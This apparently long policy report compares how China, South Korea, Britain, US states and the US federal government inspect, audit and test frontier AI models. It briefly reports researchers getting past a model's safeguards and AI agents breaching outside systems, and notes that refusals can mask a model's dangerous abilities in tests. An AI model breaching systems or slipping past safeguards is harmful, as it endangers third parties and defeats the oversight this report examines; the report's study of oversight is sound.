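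Article 19 does not require inspectors to suspect a violation before they inspect. Several authorities, including those responsible for the internet, public security, industry and education, may inspect within their own fields. Users can also report a service they believe breaks the rules. Everyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection must keep commercial secrets and personal information confidential.

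A provider that refuses to cooperate may face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal data or scientific progress. Where those laws set no penalty, authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. In AGORA's translation, Article 20 also lets the CAC have other bodies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which presumably include blocking them.

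Suspension puts more pressure on a company than a single fine does, because the provider loses its customers until it satisfies the authorities.

China has since added rules on particular uses of AI, including rules on labelling AI-generated content that companies have had to follow since 1 September 2025, according to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Labels show the public that a machine made a picture or a text, but do not help a regulator examine the model that made it. In 2024, Chinese scholars proposed a single law covering AI in general, but Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

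### What South Korean officials may inspect

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act (also known as the AI Framework Act), took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it using the investigation powers in Article 40.

Article 40 allows officials to enter an AI company's offices and examine its ledgers and documents. According to Asia Economy, the ministry added it late in the legislative process, at a committee meeting in November 2024, and told lawmakers that it needed the power to investigate problems such as deepfake crimes.

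The ministry must suspect a violation before it investigates. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the suspicion may concern any of three sets of duties:

- telling users about generative AI and labelling what it produces;
- managing the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power;
- keeping "high-impact" AI safe and reliable, which covers sensitive uses such as medical devices and hiring.

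Officials may then visit the company, require it to submit relevant data, and examine business records, operational documents and other important material. If the ministry confirms a violation, it can order the company to stop and correct it.

The Future of Privacy Forum describes no power that clearly lets the ministry query a model, remove its safeguards or inspect its weights. The ministry could argue that weights are "relevant data", since they are stored as numbers in a file. A company would have good grounds to contest that bold reading, because the ministry justified the power by pointing to deepfakes. Article 40 is therefore closer to the European Commission's power to demand information than to its power to evaluate a model.

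### Few systems fall under the strictest Korean duties

The duties on large systems apply only to those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and be risky enough to have a broad, significant effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Park found that no Korean model had reached the computing threshold and that only a few American ones probably had.

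The power to visit offices is of limited use against those American developers, because their models and most of their engineers are likely to be abroad. The Act partly addresses this by making large foreign companies without a Korean office appoint a local representative. A company counts as large if, for example, it averages at least a million daily users in South Korea. The representative gives officials someone in the country to question and must submit the company's safety results to the ministry.

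The ministry has also interpreted "high-impact" narrowly. Its guidelines cover hiring only when it is fully automated, so they probably don't cover a tool that ranks applicants for a human recruiter. According to Park, the ministry said few current uses qualified apart from highly automated self-driving cars.

Even when a hiring tool qualifies, the Act mainly protects the tool's "user", which the ministry takes to mean the company doing the hiring, not the rejected applicant. The ministry also does not normally treat the hiring company as an AI business with duties under the Act, so an investigation into unfair hiring would have to focus on the tool's developer or seller.

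### What happens if a company refuses

The maximum fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won (about $21,000). Sources disagree about whether a company can be fined for refusing an inspection. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusal among the offences. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) lists only three: failing to appoint a local representative, failing to tell users about AI, and disobeying a corrective order. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the same three.

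If the shorter list is correct, the Act itself sets no fine for turning inspectors away. The ministry can fine a company that disobeys a corrective order, but it issues such orders after confirming a violation, which is difficult without evidence from an inspection. If Cooley is right, there is a penalty, but it is far below the EU's maximum and would have little effect on a large developer.

Officials face harsher penalties than companies. Anyone who leaks a company's confidential information obtained through work under the Act can be imprisoned for up to three years, according to ITIF.

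Suppose the ministry suspects that an American developer never assessed the hacking abilities of a model above the computing threshold. It could demand the assessment through the developer's Korean representative. If the developer reported that the model was poor at hacking, officials could ask for the test records behind that claim, but they would have no clear right to repeat the tests with the model's safeguards removed. They could try the public version through an ordinary customer account, but it might refuse every hacking request. If officials found a violation in the records and the developer ignored an order to correct it, the fine would be at most 30 million won.

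### The grace period covers investigations as well as fines

According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry has generally deferred investigations and fines for at least a year from the Act's start in January 2026. It makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The law firm Shin & Kim says the grace period also covers corrective orders.

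The ministry has deferred investigations as well as fines. This gives companies time to prepare, but officials could have started inspecting companies and learning how they work if the grace period had covered only fines. In the hacking example, the ministry would probably have to wait until someone had suffered serious harm before investigating.

Businesses had lobbied against Article 40. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported concerns that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. A draft decree then let the ministry skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if a complaint was frivolous or meant to obstruct officials. These exceptions spare companies some pointless inspections, but do not limit what officials may demand once an investigation begins.

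ITIF, a US think tank, argued that officials should request only information strictly necessary to check compliance, such as records of how a company manages risks. It also proposed authorising South Korea's AI safety institute to test AI systems already in use and publish the results. The two proposals are compatible because tests of a deployed system can reveal how it behaves without exposing a company's business records.

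Other Korean laws may have more immediate force. In February 2025, before the AI Basic Act took effect, South Korea's data protection authority announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible privacy violations. The authority also planned preliminary on-site inspections of AI services, including AI agents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This could become a basis for testing models directly if lawmakers included a right of access.

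In November, the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). It plans separate legislation for defence and security, which the Act excludes.

### Testing by consent in the United Kingdom

Britain has taken a different approach from South Korea. Park places it among the countries that adapt each sector's rules instead of passing one law for all AI. In its 2023 white paper on AI, the British government wrote, "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." Under this approach, a regulator's right to examine an AI model depends on the law for that regulator's sector, and a general-purpose model may be used in many sectors.

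AISI tests such models for several kinds of risk, but it does so by agreement with their developers. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats the name change as part of a wider shift away from the language of safety in international AI policy.

Companies have voluntarily given AISI deeper access than Article 40 clearly guarantees to South Korean officials. AISI has tested versions of models with reduced safeguards. South Korea's ministry can demand a company's records of such tests but has no clear right to run its own.

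The weakness of the British arrangement is that developers can also limit the access they give. Anthropic, for example, allowed less than a week for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where access depends on consent alone, AISI cannot fine a developer that refuses more time or keep the model off the market until testing is finished.

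## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: disclosure and audits

Three US states require the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws gives state officials a right to query a model or see its weights. Only Illinois requires outside audits, which start in 2028, and auditors will mainly check a company's records.

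### The audit clause in California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to CSIS, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost at least $100 million in computing, along with some fine-tuned models. It also included a "kill switch" rule on shutting down dangerous models.

The bill would have required developers, from January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following its rules. According to the California Legislature's summary, the state's Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted audit report. The audit clause would not have given officials access to the model itself.

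Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic tasks (Governor of California, 2024). He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Both objections concerned which models the bill covered, not audits. An expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto proposed independent tests of the models themselves.

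### What California's SB 53 requires

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a start-up with a very large model but little revenue would be exempt from them. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had passed that level and about fifteen more had passed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵, according to CSIS. More have probably passed both since.

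A covered developer must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also give the state two kinds of information:

- **Incident reports.** A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the threat is imminent, it must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.
- **Risks from internal use.** A large developer must send the same office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

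The second duty covers internal models, which the EU Code's rules on outside testing exclude. But California officials receive only the company's own summary and have no right to test the model.

Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, to start in 2030, but removed it before the final vote "to address opposition concerns", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators and requires them only to disclose whether they did.

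The Attorney General can seek a fine of $1 million per violation, according to Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, considered the penalties relatively weak, even compared with the EU's. He called the law a step forward but wanted technically robust third-party evaluations, as Fortune (2025) reported.

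### What New York's RAISE Act requires

New York's law has a similar history. The law firm Fisher Phillips described the 2025 bill as requiring independent audits and safety protocols before a model's release. CSIS found that the audit requirement met "fierce opposition" and that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 omitted it. As in California, developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

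New York legislators also removed whistleblower protections, which California and Illinois have. An employee who knows that a company's safety report is false can reveal this without an inspection, so the state gave up a second way of learning that a developer had misled it.

New York's RAISE Act covers the same developers as SB 53's main duties. It requires them to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

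### Why Illinois went further

Illinois kept its audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Members of both parties sponsored it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the bill with the California and New York laws, which generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

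The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "frontier developer" as any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large ones need a safety framework and an audit.

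From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, main owners and contacts. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the agency does not have to judge whether the model is safe.

The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm expects the three states' rules to work as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. Audits may start sooner, since leading AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

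### Who may carry out an Illinois audit

A large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 sets rules for safety frameworks and public reports, and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported incidents, because that requirement is in Section 15.

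The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. It would not need a licence, because the Act does not create a system for approving auditors.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's results. This rule does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year, and the Act does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The EU Code's ban on financial dependence is stricter, at least as written.

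### Whether the auditor can examine the model

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not specify whether "materials" includes the model. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reported that the law would enable "independent inspections of AI systems", which goes further than the Act's wording.

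There are good reasons to read the clause as covering only records. "Materials" usually means documents, and the clause's only example is unredacted documents. The Act defines "model weight" and uses the term elsewhere, including in its cybersecurity rules, but the audit clause does not mention weights, API access or versions of the model with reduced safeguards. The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer followed its own procedures, and records can often show this.

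An auditor could reasonably argue for testing the model itself. Section 10 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit of that section should presumably check such statements. If a developer claims that its model gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon, the most direct check is to test the model. The developer could reply that the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, and that its internal test results are enough to show that its claim meets this standard.

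Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biological weapons test before each release and to delay any model that scores above 20%. If its records show that it ran the test and the model scored 2%, an auditor could correctly report that the developer followed its framework. But the model may have scored 2% because it refused most of the questions, as gpt-oss did. The auditor would need access to the model to find out, unless the records included a test with the refusals removed.

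A developer can give the auditor such access voluntarily. It can also promise outside testing in its framework, and the state can then fine it for breaking the promise. Illinois can therefore enforce model testing indirectly, but only on terms the developer has written and can revise. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

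The developer may impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These rules make leaks less likely, but an auditor who cannot take notes would struggle to compare thousands of test results.

### What the public and the state receive

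The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose any conflicts of interest and explain the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor tested the model or only read about it.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

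State officials can request the report too, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. Illinois's law is weaker here than California's vetoed bill, which would have given the Attorney General the unredacted report. The developer must keep a full copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist if a dispute reaches court.

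Large developers must also send the emergency management agency a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. As in California, the developers write these summaries themselves.

### Penalties for refusing an audit

A developer that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If it skipped the audit five years in a row and each year counted as one violation, the fines would total at most $13 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the first fine would be at most 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3% for refusing access.

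The Act does not list a separate penalty for withholding materials from an auditor. The Attorney General would probably have to argue that an audit done without the necessary materials does not satisfy the Act. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, because the Act gives neither auditors nor members of the public a right to sue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
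|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |
| Officials' right to test the model | None | None | None |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

### Whether states can check what developers tell them

Two studies from late 2026 support starting with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against a right of access, since a law could let officials examine a model and choose the tests themselves.

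*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains that California's SB 53 trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The study concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

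California currently has better-developed rules for what developers must report than ways to verify those reports. An official who doubts a report can compare it with incident reports, whistleblower accounts and tests of the public product. These sources can expose a false claim, but they depend on an accident, a willing employee or a fault that ordinary customers can find. The Attorney General might obtain more evidence through a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to bring one.

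States could also compare what a developer tells each of them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports securely. Comparing the reports could reveal inconsistencies, but not an error that a company repeated in all of them.

Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, which partly addresses the staffing problem. Federal legislation could still override the state laws before the first Illinois audit.

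### California's plans for independent testing

California has begun to build a supply of AI auditors, which SB 53 does not provide. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models under state standards. These organizations must have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and bans unregistered auditors from offering audits.

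These laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to give them access. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that verification organizations need access to a developer's internal systems. A developer can refuse that access under a voluntary framework. Virginia is at an earlier stage, with a state commission studying how to license such auditors.

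Governor Newsom wants to make outside testing compulsory. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and could order an emergency shutdown.

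On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If lawmakers pass it, California would go beyond the Illinois audits by requiring tests of the models themselves. Those tests could reveal more if the law also entitled testers to versions with reduced safeguards and enough time to use them.

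## Testing by agreement: the US executive order, CAISI and the White House accord

The US government tests unreleased AI models, although no statute entitles it to see them. Its main testing body, CAISI, relies on agreements with developers. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for models that are especially good at hacking. That month, the administration also applied export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, to two Anthropic models.

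### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

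Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement does not mention access to weights or a minimum testing period, so CAISI may have less access in these respects than the EU Code of Practice recommends for outside testers.

The public sees few of the results. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI has published comparisons of Chinese and American models, as well as research on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's consent for that work, because anyone can download the weights.

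In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

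By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article also described concerns about the centre's independence. Testers who answer to politicians may find it harder to report bad results about a company those politicians favour.

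### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to set up a testing system. NIST, CAISI's parent body, had only a consultative role.

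The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. If a model scores above a certain threshold, the director of the NSA designates it a "covered frontier model". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, said the government would review only models that were a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it by agreement.

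The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

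The system depends on developers at each step. If a developer never brings a model to the government, the order gives the NSA no right to test whether the model is covered. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order's wording. The 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice, by contrast, are a minimum.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, and Sacks dropped his opposition once the period shrank to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Sacks said the change would let developers take part without delaying their releases. The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is long enough, because testers and developers may disagree about how serious a weakness is and how to fix it, and repairs take time.

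If the tests are unfinished after the 30 days, the developer can apparently release the model anyway. The order states that its section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. However, this clause does not forbid an agency from restricting a model under another law, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal authority.

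The agencies may also struggle to do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmark would need.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House had finished the framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite the agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

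The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret. If they were public, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But without revealing any questions, the government could publish how long tests last, what access developers must provide and how a developer can contest a decision. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge whether the framework gives testers what they need.

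The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, so they would avoid the main weakness of auditors whom developers pay. The extra step would take time, however, and the whole test may last no more than 30 days.

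The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a model that can find flaws in software is valuable to a bank or an electricity company, and without published criteria a rejected company cannot tell whether the decision was fair.

### How Anthropic lost access to its own market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public version of its Mythos-class models, in the second week of June. On 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, according to PBS News. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic would have to apply for individual licences and faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful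 AI* (2026)).

The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

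On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept its restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune (2026)). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune (2026)).

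Export controls are a crude tool for this purpose. A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) pointed out that they stopped allied governments from using the models for cyber defence. They also give the government no explicit right to test a model, but in this case they gave the Commerce Department leverage, because Anthropic could not sell its best products until the two sides agreed on a remedy.

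### How OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a process much like the one in the executive order, about a month before the agencies finished designing that process. OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for about a month, partly in meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and White House officials. The administration then asked the company to limit the launch, and on 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners.

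Accounts of the government's role differ. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The company called the limited launch a short-term step and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

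On 7 July, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

### Whether "voluntary" describes the practice

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They give no examples. GPT-5.6 fits best, because OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before releasing it to the public. Fable 5 fits less well, because the government intervened after the release, but Anthropic then needed clearance to put the model back on sale. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) concluded that the administration had moved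 to create the licensing regime it had disclaimed in its order.

OpenAI insisted that its own case, unlike Anthropic's, was voluntary (Fortune (2026)). This appears to be legally correct, as there is no public evidence of an order against OpenAI. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its two best models, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to fear the same treatment if it refused. That fear is probably only part of why it agreed, since a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)).

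Anthropic had also learned that refusing a government demand could have consequences. In February, the Defense Department labelled it a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. That dispute was about how the military could use a model, and there is no public report that Anthropic or OpenAI refused to let the government test one. Both companies complained about the restrictions in June but complied with them.

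The two cases show that the government could delay or interrupt a release in the summer of 2026. They are weaker evidence about releases since August, because the framework is secret and a developer that postponed a launch might never disclose the delay.

The US government lacks the European Commission's legal right to examine a model, yet it stopped the sale of one within hours of a warning. Its approach can be much faster than the Commission's, but it gives developers no published standard to meet and makes the outcome depend partly on their relations with the White House. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while seeking exemptions from regulation.

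White House pressure can also affect other governments' testers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AISI until US officials had reviewed them, as Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". AISI's December results include an unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so the request does not seem to have ended British testing. But a decision made in another country can still delay an institute that relies on consent.

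### The White House accord and its auditors

By September, the administration wanted early access to companies' models and also promises about how the companies managed safety. Developers had disclosed new cases of AI agents breaching outside systems, and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to slow development, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models.

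On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Stan lists SpaceX in place of xAI; both are Elon Musk's companies. Microsoft is on neither list, although it has an agreement with CAISI.

The accord contained four commitments but set no deadlines for them. In early December, the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

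These promises are voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive the first report a year later. The published commitment, as Stan lists it, is to "hire an external auditor", which does not specify whether the auditor may test the model or only read the company's records. Any right to a version with reduced safeguards would depend on the auditor's contract with the company.

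## Bills in Congress: private auditors, licences and resident government testers

Under the White House accord, each company can negotiate what its auditor may see. Several bills in Congress would set that access by law, but none has passed. They differ mainly over who should examine a model: a government department, a private organisation that the developer hires, or government staff who work inside the company.

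### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and access to weights

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, provide whatever the programme needs. This may include:

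- the system's underlying code;
- its training data;
- its weights;
- the software that runs it;
- detailed information about its training and design.

The department would not have to suspect a problem before asking. The word "provide" suggests that it could receive its own copy of the weights, whereas developers can give the European Commission access to weights on their own servers. The bill calls for tests at least as tough as the methods real attackers use to get past safeguards.

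A developer that did not cooperate could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The bill does not require a system to pass any test, because the programme's main purpose is to give Congress evidence for later laws. A developer that handed over everything could therefore release a model that had performed alarmingly. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. If superintelligent AI seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to propose options for managing it, potentially including nationalisation.

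The ban covers only release outside the company, but a company must cooperate once it has taken steps to begin training, so the department could ask about a model still in internal use. The bill provides for classified testing but contains no rules of its own on protecting developers' secrets. It does not override state laws. The programme would start within 90 days of enactment and end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

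A longer draft from the office of Republican Sen. Marsha Blackburn includes, under the same headings, an evaluation programme and a duty to participate.

### The Great American AI Act and its critics

The main House proposals of 2026 would have private auditors examine AI models. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which also covers jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would create licensed independent verification organizations, private bodies that regularly assess how well developers manage catastrophic risks.

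According to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, the draft would make CAISI a separate agency with $100 million a year. CAISI would license the auditors and set minimum requirements for their work, but it would not approve models before release. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft relies entirely on private audits after training and gives no federal agency a veto.

Bullock, who works at the legal research institute LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed passing it as written, partly because of its weak enforcement. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or provide records, but a developer that did both might be free to ignore the auditor's advice.

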